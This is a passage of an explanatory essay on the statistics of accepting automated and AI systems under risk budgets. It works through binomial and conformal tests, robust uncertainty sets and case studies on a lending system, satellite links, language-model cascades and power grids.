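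| True exceedance rate | 59 runs, none allowed | 400 runs, up to 11 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 30% | 89% |
| 3% | 17% | 46% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 6% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The 1% row is the lending system under the $8m budget, and the 6% row is the same system under the $5m budget, which it breaks. The longer test is better both at accepting a system that meets its budget and at rejecting one that doesn't. Even so, a system with a 3% rate fails more than half the time despite being well within the tolerance, so a developer who wants to be reasonably sure of passing has to build in a margin.

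The chance that a system that passed is within its limit depends on which systems people submit, so it can be lower than 95% even when the test has a 95% confidence level. If nine out of ten submitted systems have a 6% exceedance rate and the rest have a 1% rate, about 30% of those that pass the 59-run test are over the limit. With the 400-run test, the share is about 2%.

All these figures assume independent scenarios, so sixty consecutive months of history with one recession in them are worth far fewer than 60 independent tests. Testers must also fix the number of runs in advance. If they carry on until they see 59 clean runs in a row, a system with a 6% exceedance rate will pass after about 625 runs on average. (A refused system that comes back for another test raises a similar problem.)

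### Bounds on the rate and on the loss

Besides a pass or a fail, testers can report an upper bound on the true exceedance rate, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. After k exceedances in n runs, the bound is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer exceedances is exactly β. Any higher rate would make such a low count even less likely.

With 400 runs and 97.5% confidence, the upper bound on the exceedance rate is about 2.5% after four exceedances, 4.9% after 11 and 5.2% after 12. A 5% tolerance therefore allows at most 11 exceedances.

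An order-statistic bound gives the same result in dollars. The testers sort the losses by size and take, for example, the twelfth largest of 400. This loss is below the true 95th percentile only if 11 or fewer runs had losses at or above that percentile. That is unlikely, because each run has at least a 5% chance of such a loss. The twelfth-largest loss is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with at least 97.5% confidence. For the lending system, it will almost always be $6m, the true 95th percentile. With 59 runs, the testers have to use the largest loss, which will be $40m in 45% of tests.

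*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea from one percentile to the whole distribution. For every observed loss, the method calculates a lower bound on the share of cases with that loss or less, and the bounds all hold at once with the stated confidence. A tester can use the resulting curve to bound any percentile, the mean and the tail average, and can choose among these statistics after seeing the data.

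The bounds are much tighter for percentiles than for tail averages. In one experiment, Snell and colleagues tuned an image-recognition model whose loss ran from 0 to 1. Their best bound for a percentile was 0.166, and the actual value was 0.132. For the tail average, the best bound was 0.419 and the actual value was 0.207.

The gap comes from losses that the testers have not seen. After 400 runs, at 95% confidence, up to 0.75% of scenarios could still have losses above anything in the sample. If the most the lending system can lose in a month is $100m, those scenarios alone could add

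0.75% × $100m / 5% = $15m

to the tail average over the worst 5%. No 400-run test can then establish a $10m limit on the tail average at that confidence level without further assumptions about the losses. If there is no maximum loss, no number of runs is enough.

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the same technique to choosing instructions for a language model, and its bounds hold for all the selected instructions at once. Deng, Zollo and colleagues bound the distribution from both sides in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*. This lets them limit how unequally losses fall on different people, for example by limiting the gap between the median losses of two groups.

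### When developers use the scenarios to build the system

The discussion so far assumes that the system is fixed before the test. If developers also use the test scenarios to design or tune the system, it will tend to do better on them than on new ones. Three methods deal with this directly, and quantile risk control can too.

| Method | What it guarantees | Randomness covered | Main assumptions |
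|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach | With confidence 1 − β, the optimised design exceeds its limit in at most a share ε of new scenarios | Scenarios used in the design | Independent draws; convex problem |
| Learn then Test | With confidence 1 − β, every setting that passes keeps its average loss or exceedance rate within the limit | Test scenarios | Independent draws; a valid p-value for each setting |
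| Quantile risk control | With confidence 1 − β, the bounds on all percentiles and tail averages hold together | Test scenarios | Independent draws; a known maximum loss for tail averages |
| Conformal risk control | The expected loss in the next case is within the limit | Test scenarios and the next case together | Exchangeable cases; bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious |

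Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach in the 2000s for control engineering. A designer draws N scenarios and finds the best design that stays within the limit in every one. A bank might choose caps on ten types of loan to maximise expected profit while keeping the loss in each scenario to at most $8m.

The problem is convex if losses are proportional to the amounts lent. In that case, at most ten of the scenarios, one for each cap, determine the solution, and the designer could drop any of the others without changing it. A new scenario breaks the limit only if it would help determine the solution when added to the set. Since all N + 1 scenarios come from the same source, the chance of that is at most 10/(N + 1).

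Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, use the standard sample size for a confidence level as well as a tolerance. With d design choices, it is

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d).

For ten caps, a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, this gives 520 scenarios. A later, exact version of the theorem by Campi and Simone Garatti reduces the number to 311. With a single design choice, the exact version requires 59, the same as the zero-exceedance test. The number grows roughly in proportion to the number of design choices, d, so the method suits a handful of settings around a trained model but not the millions of parameters inside one, where the problem is not convex anyway.

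A certified design may also perform poorly. Chi and colleagues used the approach to fit polynomials that predict how systems such as network protocols behave as conditions vary. At the prescribed sample sizes, the certified fit could have very large coefficients and generalise badly. In their experiments, they used a smoother fit without a certificate and checked the results on fresh, independent samples.

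### Correcting for many candidates

Suppose a developer submits 20 systems, each with an exceedance rate just above 5%, and each goes through its own 59-run test. Each system has a less than 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the bank then adopts whichever system passed, the real confidence level is far below 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides β by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at β = 0.25%, which takes 117 clean runs instead of 59. With a thousand candidates, each would need 194, so the required number of runs rises slowly. In a 400-run test with 20 candidates, each is allowed at most eight exceedances, and the lending system would still pass 98% of the time. The correction is valid even if all the candidates are tested on the same scenarios.

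Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this into a general method for tuning a trained model:

1. List the candidate settings, such as different approval thresholds for a lending system.
2. For each setting, assume that it breaks the limit, and calculate a p-value, a measure of how surprising the test results would be if that were true.
3. Accept the settings whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number tried.
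4. Choose any accepted setting, for instance the most profitable one.

For a percentile limit, the p-value is the probability that a system whose exceedance rate exactly equals the tolerance would produce as few exceedances as were observed, or fewer. Four exceedances in 400 runs, against a tolerance of 5%, give a p-value of about 0.000012. That is low enough to pass even if the bank had tried 1,000 settings. The guarantee covers all accepted settings at once, so the bank can use the same data to choose between them. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

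The bank can avoid the correction if it has a good idea in advance of which settings are safest. It tests the settings from safest to least safe, each at the full β, and stops at the first failure. The bank must choose the order without looking at the test data. It can accept a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most β. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this method accepted many more good settings than Bonferroni in their experiments.

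No such correction is needed when one system is tested against several limits and must pass every test. A system that breaks a limit can be accepted only if it passes that limit's test, which happens with probability at most β. The extra tests do make the bank more likely to refuse a good system.

### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a different kind of guarantee, that the expected loss in the next case is within a target. The method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the test results, then picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss within the target. The cases have to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence.

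If the bank counts each exceedance as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the rule for k exceedances in n runs is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 400 runs and a 5% tolerance, this permits 19 exceedances, compared with 11 in the earlier test. The number is higher because the expectation is over both the test data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. A test that by chance leads to a bad choice can therefore be offset by another that leads to an overcautious one.

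Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical-imaging model. They set a target of 10% for the share of growth tissue the model misses and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although part of the spread comes from the limited number of images used to measure each result. A hospital that calibrates its model once relies on a single split, so its miss rate could exceed 10% even if the average across splits does not.

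*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to accept or refuse a finished system. Applied to the lending system and its $5m budget, the rule would pass the system in 17% of 400-run tests, even though the true exceedance rate is 6%. The guarantee still holds because it counts a refusal as zero loss, which makes the average exceedance rate 17% of 6%, or about 1%. A bank needs a confidence level instead if it wants to know whether the system it is about to switch on meets its limit.

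Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. A stricter approval threshold reduces a bank's credit losses but increases wrongful refusals, so a loss that includes both can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that, without this condition, the expected loss can be almost as large as the maximum possible, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each setting's loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which restores the guarantee but can force a very cautious choice.

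Several papers relax this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that leaving out one test case does not change the outcome much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) changes the search to start from the setting believed safest and move towards more aggressive ones. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with m possible settings and n test cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount of order √(ln m / n). For 20 settings and 400 cases, that expression is about 0.09. If we ignore the constant factor, the possible excess is larger than a 5% tolerance, so the result is useful mainly with much more data.

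*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the further condition that the most conservative action must always meet the target. A lending system can satisfy this by refusing every applicant, but other systems may have no setting that always meets the target.

### Two trials with tight budgets

*When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?* (Sharma, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a method for forecasting the capacity of Starlink satellite internet links and shows what happens when no setting is safe enough. A network operator that promises more capacity than a link has will drop some users' connections, so it sets a budget for how often the forecast may be too high. The method then chooses a suitably cautious forecast. Sharma and colleagues tried a range of budgets on four datasets.

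| Budget | Chicago | Osnabrück, first dataset | Victoria | Osnabrück, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% or 15% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 7.0% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 20.9% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.4% |
| 35% | 37.8% | 29.5% | 19.4% | 40.5% |

On every dataset, the three tightest budgets gave identical results, because the method could choose only between the 15th and 40th percentiles of predicted capacity and returned the 15th each time. It exceeded the 5% budget on all four datasets, by factors of 1.4 to 3.7. It met the 15% budget on two of them, but only because the 15th percentile happened to be cautious enough there. More test data would not have helped, because the method could not choose a percentile below the 15th.

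The results originally reported for the method covered only a 35% budget, so the problem did not show. Even at 35%, the method succeeded on all three datasets only when the test data came from the same period as the calibration data. Before relying on a method like this, an institution could request a much tighter budget than it needs and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

Sun and colleagues had a different problem with a chain of three small language models. The cheapest model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to the next. They divided a budget for wrong answers among the three models, chose confidence thresholds on one set of questions, and then tested whether each model stayed within its share on 318 to 384 new questions. The chain passed only if all three models did.

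The chain passed on all three question sets at a budget of 45% wrong answers. The smallest budget it passed was 35% on general-knowledge questions, where it failed at 30%; 30% on mathematics problems, where it failed at 20% and 25%; and 40% on a test of common-sense reasoning, where it failed at every budget tried from 20% to 35%. Few institutions would tolerate error rates like these, though larger models would presumably make fewer errors.

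The failures had at least two causes. One was that the budget was divided among the models in advance, so one model could not use what the others had left over. On the mathematics problems, with a total budget of 25%, the three models' corrected error rates added up to only 18%, but the third model still failed because it gave 11 wrong answers out of 384 and its share of the budget allowed 10.

With the limit set at 30% on the general-knowledge questions, the corrected error rates added up to 57%. The first model's rate was 35%, against a share of 18%, and the second's was 21%, against a share of 8%. Both models had stayed within their shares on the 255 questions that Sun and colleagues used to set the thresholds, and exceeded them only on new questions.

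Even where the chain passed, the middle model alone was a better choice. In the comparison at a 45% budget, it was more accurate and cheaper on all three question sets. Sun and colleagues say the guarantee applies only to a budget fixed beforehand, so an institution cannot try several budgets and then claim the smallest one that passed.

### Rates too small to test

Under the zero-exceedance rule, confirming aviation's one-in-a-billion target by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

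Butler and Finelli also rejected the two obvious ways to reduce the testing. Developers can extrapolate from how quickly they are finding and fixing bugs, but the extrapolation is not reliable enough to support such a low failure rate. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and multiply the versions' failure rates, but showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as showing the low rate directly.

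Simulation makes it possible to test for lower rates, but only up to a point. Even if all 500,000 sessions in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation had been free of catastrophes, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 6 in a million. An annual tolerance of 1% would require a rate of 1 in 100 million, and showing that would take 300 million sessions without a catastrophe. At rates that low, errors in the simulator may matter more than the number of runs.

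Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating on dangerous scenarios. In importance sampling, testers simulate these scenarios more often than they really occur, then give each one less weight in the result. Suppose a lending system suffers a ruinous loss only when a severe recession and a long failure of the credit data feed happen in the same month. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance in any month, the true rate of ruinous loss is one in a million per month.

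The testers raise both probabilities to one half, so that a quarter of the simulated months have both problems. Each of those months gets a weight of

(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.000004.

A test of 400 runs would produce about 100 ruinous months, so the estimated rate would be (100 / 400) × 0.000004, or one in a million. The standard error would be about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need around 130 million runs for the same precision.

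The saving depends on what the testers know before they start. They have to know which conditions are dangerous, because the 400 runs are unlikely to reveal a different cause of ruin that is also one in a million. They also need the true probabilities to calculate the weights. If half of all long feed failures actually happen during severe recessions, the real rate is 500 times higher than the estimate. For an AI agent that reads free text, nobody knows how probable a particular message is, so there may be no reliable weights.

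Another technique, called splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. Testers run the system until some scenarios cross a first warning level, restart many copies from those points, and repeat at higher levels. If one run in ten crosses each level, they can reach a one-in-a-million event in six stages, or 6,000 runs at a thousand runs per stage. This works for losses that build up gradually, such as those from bad loans. Splitting doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a loss that happens all at once, such as a single irrevocable payment to the wrong account, because there is no earlier stage to restart from.

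## What if the world differs from the test scenarios?

More test runs reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a scenario generator that gives scenarios the wrong probabilities. A percentile depends on both the system and the distribution of scenarios, so it can change while the system stays the same.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in pictures. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but a German customer can rely only on the 90.7% figure.

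### Where scenarios come from

Historical records contain realistic combinations of events. Their main gap is rare events. In 20 years of monthly records, conditions with a 1% chance of occurring in any given month appear two or three times on average, and there is a 9% chance that they never appear. Records also depend on past decisions. A bank knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, and a new system may approve many of those applicants.

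A simulator can produce a million months, including conditions that have never occurred. But it contains only the mechanisms its builders put in. If they left out a link between recessions and failures of the credit data feed, the simulated months will not include it.

Experts can add stress cases that are missing from both. These cases usually come without probabilities, so exceeding a limit in three of ten stress cases does not mean a system has a 30% exceedance rate. Wiesbrock has a similar objection to combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of features about equally to reduce the number of tests. Such testing is good at finding failures, but the share of tests that fail does not estimate how often the system will fail in use.

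Wiesbrock's alternative starts from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as the type of track, the weather and the signals for an automatic train. Experts divide the domain into classes, state how common each feature is, and add rules for how features depend on one another, such as temperatures being higher in summer. Software then calculates the probability of every combination. This is much less work than asking experts about each combination separately, and Wiesbrock reports that even rough models did better than combinatorial testing in earlier experiments. The frequencies still come from incomplete records or someone's judgement.

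### Sets of conditions and sets of distributions

An institution that doubts its probabilities can require its limits to hold across an uncertainty set, which can be a set of conditions or a set of probability distributions. The two kinds of set lead to very different rules. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the first to work by Soyster in 1973 and the second to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

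A set of conditions might include every month with unemployment up to 12% and a data failure of up to five days. The system must stay within its limit in all of them. The conditions have no probabilities attached, so the bank can limit only the worst case. If the set includes the conditions behind the $40m months, the original lending system breaks any limit below $40m, however rare those months are.

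A set of distributions keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in them. The $40m months may then occur, as long as they are rare enough under every distribution in the set. Percentile budgets need this kind of set. The institution usually builds it around its own best estimate, called the reference distribution, and chooses a radius, which is the furthest the true distribution may lie from that estimate.

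### Moving a share of the probability

The simplest way to measure the distance is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is also the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A set with radius r therefore allows for up to a share r of the bank's probability being in the wrong place. That probability may move anywhere, including to conditions that the generator leaves out.

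The effect on a percentile takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the probability of an exceedance under the bank's own estimate. In the worst case, a share r moves from scenarios within the limit to scenarios above it, and the probability of an exceedance becomes p + r. No distribution in the set can give a higher figure. The limit therefore holds across the whole set if

p + r ≤ ε, or equivalently p ≤ ε − r.

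The bank can test its system on the original scenarios as usual, but with a tolerance of ε − r instead of ε. In terms of percentiles, this means that

worst-case α-percentile = original (α + r)-percentile,

provided that α + r is no more than 100%. Beyond that point, the percentile has no upper bound unless the loss itself has one.

For the original lending system, moving 1% of the probability raises the 99th percentile from $6m to $40m, because the worst-case 99th percentile is the original 100th. The 95th percentile becomes the original 96th, which is still $6m. It jumps to $40m only when r passes 4%.

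The mean and the tail average respond to smaller errors in the scenarios than the percentile does. If the largest possible monthly loss, $100m, becomes 1 percentage point more likely and a $1m loss becomes 1 point less likely, the mean rises from $1.64m to $2.63m and the average of the worst 5% of months rises from $12.8m to $31.6m. The percentile is insensitive to small errors in the scenarios for the same reason that it is insensitive to the size of extreme losses.

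*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives a more general version of the result, in which a robust chance constraint becomes an ordinary one with a stricter tolerance. Its variation distance is twice r, so it subtracts half that distance from the tolerance. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls the stricter tolerance a "perturbed risk level".

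A stricter tolerance also requires more testing. With a 5% tolerance at 95% confidence, the zero-exceedance test requires 59 clean runs if r is zero, 74 if r is 1%, and 299 if r is 4%. If r is 5% or more, a system can pass only if its design rules out losses above the limit, for example by capping how much it may lend.

### Other ways to measure the distance

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities. If the bank gives scenario i a probability pᵢ and an alternative distribution gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) over all scenarios. For the chance of a loss above $8m to rise from 1% to 5%, the radius has to be at least

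0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) = 0.041.

With this measure, a scenario that has zero probability under the bank's estimate also has zero probability under every distribution in the set. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this weakness among its reasons for using a different distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review with the same title as the one by Kuhn and colleagues, reports that new scenarios can appear and existing ones can disappear under total variation, but that scenarios can only disappear under Kullback–Leibler. A Kullback–Leibler set therefore doesn't protect a bank against scenarios its generator leaves out.

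Such a set can also be very demanding when the tolerance is small. With a radius of 0.01, a tolerance of 5% becomes about 2.5%, but a tolerance of 0.1% becomes about 1.7 in 100 million. Total variation has a similar problem, since r has to be smaller than the tolerance. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* proposes another measure, the relative variation distance, for the low tolerances common in control engineering.

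The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the probability moves as well as how much of it moves. It is the lowest possible total of share times distance. Suppose the bank measures distance in dollars of loss. The cheapest way to break the $8m budget is to move four percentage points of probability from $6m to just over $8m, which costs

4% × $2m = $80,000.

The original system therefore meets its budget for any radius up to $80,000. Yang, Jiang and Lyu (2026) state the general condition in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs*: a limit holds if the smallest shift from the test distribution that would produce the permitted failure rate is at least as large as the radius. In practice, the bank would usually measure distances between conditions, so it would have to decide how many percentage points of unemployment count as the same distance as a day without credit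 data.

A radius of zero includes only the observed data. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a large enough radius includes every distribution that makes a single scenario certain, so the rule becomes a worst-case limit over a set of conditions.

A moment-based set contains every distribution with given summary figures, most often a mean and a variance. A formula that follows from results in Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Case Distorted Utility under Moment Ambiguity*, gives the highest percentile in the set:

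worst-case α-percentile = mean + standard deviation × √(α / (1 − α)).

The original system's mean monthly loss is $1.64m, with a standard deviation of about $4.0m. The highest possible 95th percentile for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation is $19.1m, over three times the actual figure. The distribution that produces it has a loss of about $19.1m in just over 5% of months and $0.7m in the rest, which is nothing like the bank's data. Kuhn and colleagues make the general criticism that very different distributions can have the same moments.

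The table shows how large each set can get before a system exceeds the budget of $8m at the 95th percentile. The cautious system loses $1.9m in every scenario.

| Set | Original system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Passes up to r = 4% | Passes up to r = 5% |
| Kullback–Leibler | Passes up to 0.041 | Passes at any radius |
| Wasserstein (in dollars of loss) | Passes up to $80,000 | Passes up to $305,000 |
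| Same mean and variance | Fails, at $19.1m | Passes, at $1.9m |

The two systems are almost equally safe by total variation, but the cautious one has nearly four times the margin by the Wasserstein distance. Its perfect results in the second and fourth rows come from limits of the sets used there. It never had a large loss in the test scenarios, so one set cannot include such a loss, and the variance the other set relies on is zero. An institution can use more than one type of set, since *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) allows different types in the same problem.

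### The radius as a statement of risk appetite

Under total variation, a bank with a tolerance of 5% and a radius of 3% applies the same test as a bank with a tolerance of 2% and complete trust in its scenarios. The radius is therefore also a measure of risk appetite. If the board sets the tolerance and leaves the radius to the team that builds the simulator, that team can make the rule much looser or stricter without changing the tolerance.

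A larger radius can also reduce earnings. The bank in the earlier example could choose between system A, which earned $10m a month with a 5% chance of an exceedance, system C, which earned $9.8m with a 3% chance, and system B, which earned $9m with a 1% chance. With a tolerance of 5% and no allowance for wrong scenarios, the bank picks A. With a radius of 2%, it picks C and earns $0.2m a month less than with A. With a radius of 4%, it picks B and earns $1m a month less than with A.

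Economists call the preference for known over unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix, and many prefer the first even when the second offers equal or better odds. Kuhn and colleagues connect worst-case rules over sets of distributions to a formal theory of such preferences. An institution may be right to share this preference, but it should allow for it only once. If the simulator's builders have already raised the probability of a recession to be safe, adding a radius counts the same caution twice.

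### A test on language-model traffic

Li and colleagues tested a moment-based set on the problem of a company that runs a language model and must reserve computing capacity a day ahead. Under the contract in their model, the company owes its customer a credit when the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the day's load exceeds the reserved capacity by a large enough margin. The credit rises in steps up to a cap, and a day counts as a violation if the weighted total is above 220.

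The traffic data came from BurstGPT, a public record of requests to language models. Li and colleagues grouped 1.4 million requests into five-minute loads over 60 days. Each method used the previous 14 days to set capacity for the next day, which left 46 days for the test. The loads were very uneven, with a mean of 101 units and a 99th percentile of 1,208.

| Planning method | Violation days | Average daily credit |
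|---|---|---|
| Worst case over the moment set | 5 | 68.5 |
| Normal distribution fitted to past load | 13 | 118.3 |
| Percentiles of past load | 18 | 143.9 |
| Lognormal distribution fitted to past load | 19 | 159.2 |

The robust plan could not have come last in this comparison. The other three methods each assume one distribution from inside the moment set, so the robust plan always reserves at least as much capacity as they do, and any day it violates the target, they do too. The test measures the size of the gap and how much capacity protection requires. The plan met its target on 89.1% of days with an average capacity of 701 units. Reaching 97.8%, with a single violation day, took 1,023 units, and removing that last violation took 2,313.

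When Li and colleagues tightened the planning budgets, the method based on past percentiles reached 95.7%, with only one more violation day than the robust plan. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how cautious each method was at the original budgets. The robust plan's clearest gain was over another robust method, which calculates a separate worst case for each of the three percentiles. Both had five violation days, but the other method needed 788 units, so treating the percentiles jointly saved 11%.

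The five remaining violations fell on days when the load became much more volatile than in the previous two weeks. The moment set includes distributions of any shape, but only those with the mean and variance of the past 14 days, so it offers no protection when the variance changes.

### A test on power grids

A grid operator has to know whether the failure of any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible failure is slow, so operators use a quick approximation to score the danger of each one and skip the full calculation for those with low scores. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) sets the cut-off score from past data so that at most 15% of the skipped failures would cause an overload. It then simulates heavier loads on three public test networks.

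The rate stayed within the 15% budget on one network, the IEEE 300-bus system, but reached 50% to 86% on the other two, the IEEE 118-bus and PEGASE systems. The approximation became unreliable under heavy load, so scores that had previously indicated safety often accompanied overloads. On PEGASE, 97% of the dangerous failures received a score that predicted no overload. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in could not bring the rate much below 50%. In a separate PEGASE test, a 10% safety margin made almost no difference (33.6% with the margin and 33.5% without).

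An uncertainty set would not have helped this rule. The increase from 15% to 50% means that at least 35% of the probability moved, so a total variation set would need a radius of at least 35% to include that shift. With a tolerance of 15%, such a set is useless once its radius reaches 15%.

The system under test can also cause the shift. Manoharan replaced the usual way of sharing out generation on the IEEE 300-bus network with a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible line failures. For the same loads, the share of failures that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. A cut-off based on past data had stayed within budget in the first test on this network. With the new controller and a more heavily loaded grid, the rate among the skipped failures was 16.6%, slightly over budget. A lending system could have a similar effect if its quick approvals attracted applicants whom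 other banks had refused.

Manoharan's solution is to set the cut-off for each new state of the grid from fresh calculations instead of past data. The operator runs the full calculation on a random sample of failures and applies the fixed-order version of Learn then Test to the results. The rate of overloads among the skipped failures was then 1.2% or less on all three networks, and the operator still avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. With the cost-minimising controller, the rate was 4.3% and the saving fell to 16%.

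This solution needs a quick and trustworthy check. A full calculation for one line failure takes about 12 milliseconds on the IEEE 300-bus network, whereas a bank may wait years to find out whether a loan was bad. The guarantee covers the rate of overloads, not any particular line. Manoharan has not yet tested the method with a controller that learns.

### Do robustness margins conceal a risk?

A larger set protects against more errors but excludes more useful systems. Using the moment set means rejecting the original lending system at $8m because of a distribution nobody expects. Supporters of large sets can reply that nobody expected the load on those power grids to make the approximation fail either. Somebody also has to decide where the set ends, usually with little evidence, which is a harder problem for both sides.

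Control engineers often rated a design by its robustness margin, the size of the largest set of conditions in which it always works. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, object that the margin doesn't show how the design performs outside that set or how likely the system is to end up there. In their example, controller B may be a better choice than controller A, even though B's margin is 46.4 and A's is 49.6. As the set of conditions grows beyond the margin, the share in which the controller works declines more slowly for B than for A.

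A companion paper, *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007), compares the risk of instability for two controllers in two cases. In the first, conditions have a 91% chance of falling within the design set. Controller A is stable throughout the set, while controller B is unstable in 0.02% of it. But A often fails outside the set, so its overall chance of instability is 2.3%, or 112 times B's. In the second case, conditions have a 99% chance of falling within the set, and A is about 22,000 times as likely as B to be unstable. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of systems, any controller designed for a bounded set will fail under some conditions outside it.

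The same thing can happen with percentile budgets. Suppose a rival lending system loses $1m in 98% of months and $9m in the other 2%. Under total variation, it meets the $8m budget up to a radius of 3%, compared with 4% for the original system. A bank that compared only these radii would choose the original, even though the original's worst-case 95th percentile is $40m beyond its radius, compared with $9m for the rival beyond its own.

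The critique is weaker as a case against uncertainty sets in general. Both of the paper's cases are simple systems whose uncertain parameters follow known normal distributions. A designer who knew the distributions could calculate the risks directly and would not need a worst-case set. The claim that such reversals are "not uncommon" in more complex systems is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that designers seldom know how much probability a set of a given size covers. This also makes it hard to calculate a failure probability.

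Sets of distributions, unlike sets of conditions, still give partial protection if the real shift is larger than the bank allowed for. Each percentage point by which the bank underestimates the shift adds at most one point to the exceedance rate. If the bank allows for a 4% shift and the real one is 6%, the original system's rate can rise to at most 7%. This does not limit the size of the losses, so the bank would do well to follow the critics' advice and plot its results over a range of radii, including some it considers too large.

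### Choosing the edge with less guesswork

The bank can calculate the radius from the data by making the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. A system that meets its limit across the set then meets it under the true distribution with at least that confidence. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for Wasserstein sets. The radius can shrink as data accumulates, and Kuhn and colleagues describe how the rule eventually becomes an ordinary chance constraint.

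This removes the guesswork only for sampling error. The calculation gives the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from, and assumes that future months will come from the same distribution. To allow for change, the bank could measure how far its scenario distribution has moved each year and use the largest move as a minimum radius, although a future move may be larger than any on record.

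Modelling the operational domain helps in a different way, by replacing "anywhere" with particular changes that the bank considers possible. Suppose 4% of the months in the lending example are recession months, and all the $40m losses occur in them. A quarter of recession months then have a $40m loss. If the share of recession months rises to 20%, the overall rate of such losses is

20% × 25% = 5%,

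which is just within the $8m budget. This change moves 16% of the probability, four times as much as the total variation set could allow, and the system still passes. The bank can also recalculate the result for any other share of recession months without running a new test, as Wiesbrock does with the cats and dogs.

The calculation assumes that the share stays at one quarter. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but he admits that testers can hardly do this systematically. In the power-grid study, the failure rate at a given score changed with the load, so a model that divided failures by score alone would not have revealed the problem.

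Dividing the domain also shows that the lending system, which meets its budget across all months, exceeds $8m in a quarter of recession months, when the bank can least afford it. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the chance constraint to conditions similar to those the institution currently faces. In a case study on hospital staffing, they found that using only similar past cases makes the data more relevant but leaves fewer cases. In 400 simulated months, the bank would have only about 16 recession months. Even if none of them had a loss above $8m, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the exceedance rate in recessions was below 17%. The bank can simulate more recession months, but the result then depends heavily on what the simulator's builders assumed about recessions.

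## What does the mandate fix, and when does acceptance lapse?

All the tests so far apply to one system doing one job. If the bank later installs a newer model, lets the system handle mortgages or leaves it running for ten years, the original result may no longer apply. For "accepted" to have a definite meaning, the mandate has to specify the system's permitted use, configuration, limits and duration, how it will be monitored, and what takes over when the acceptance ends.

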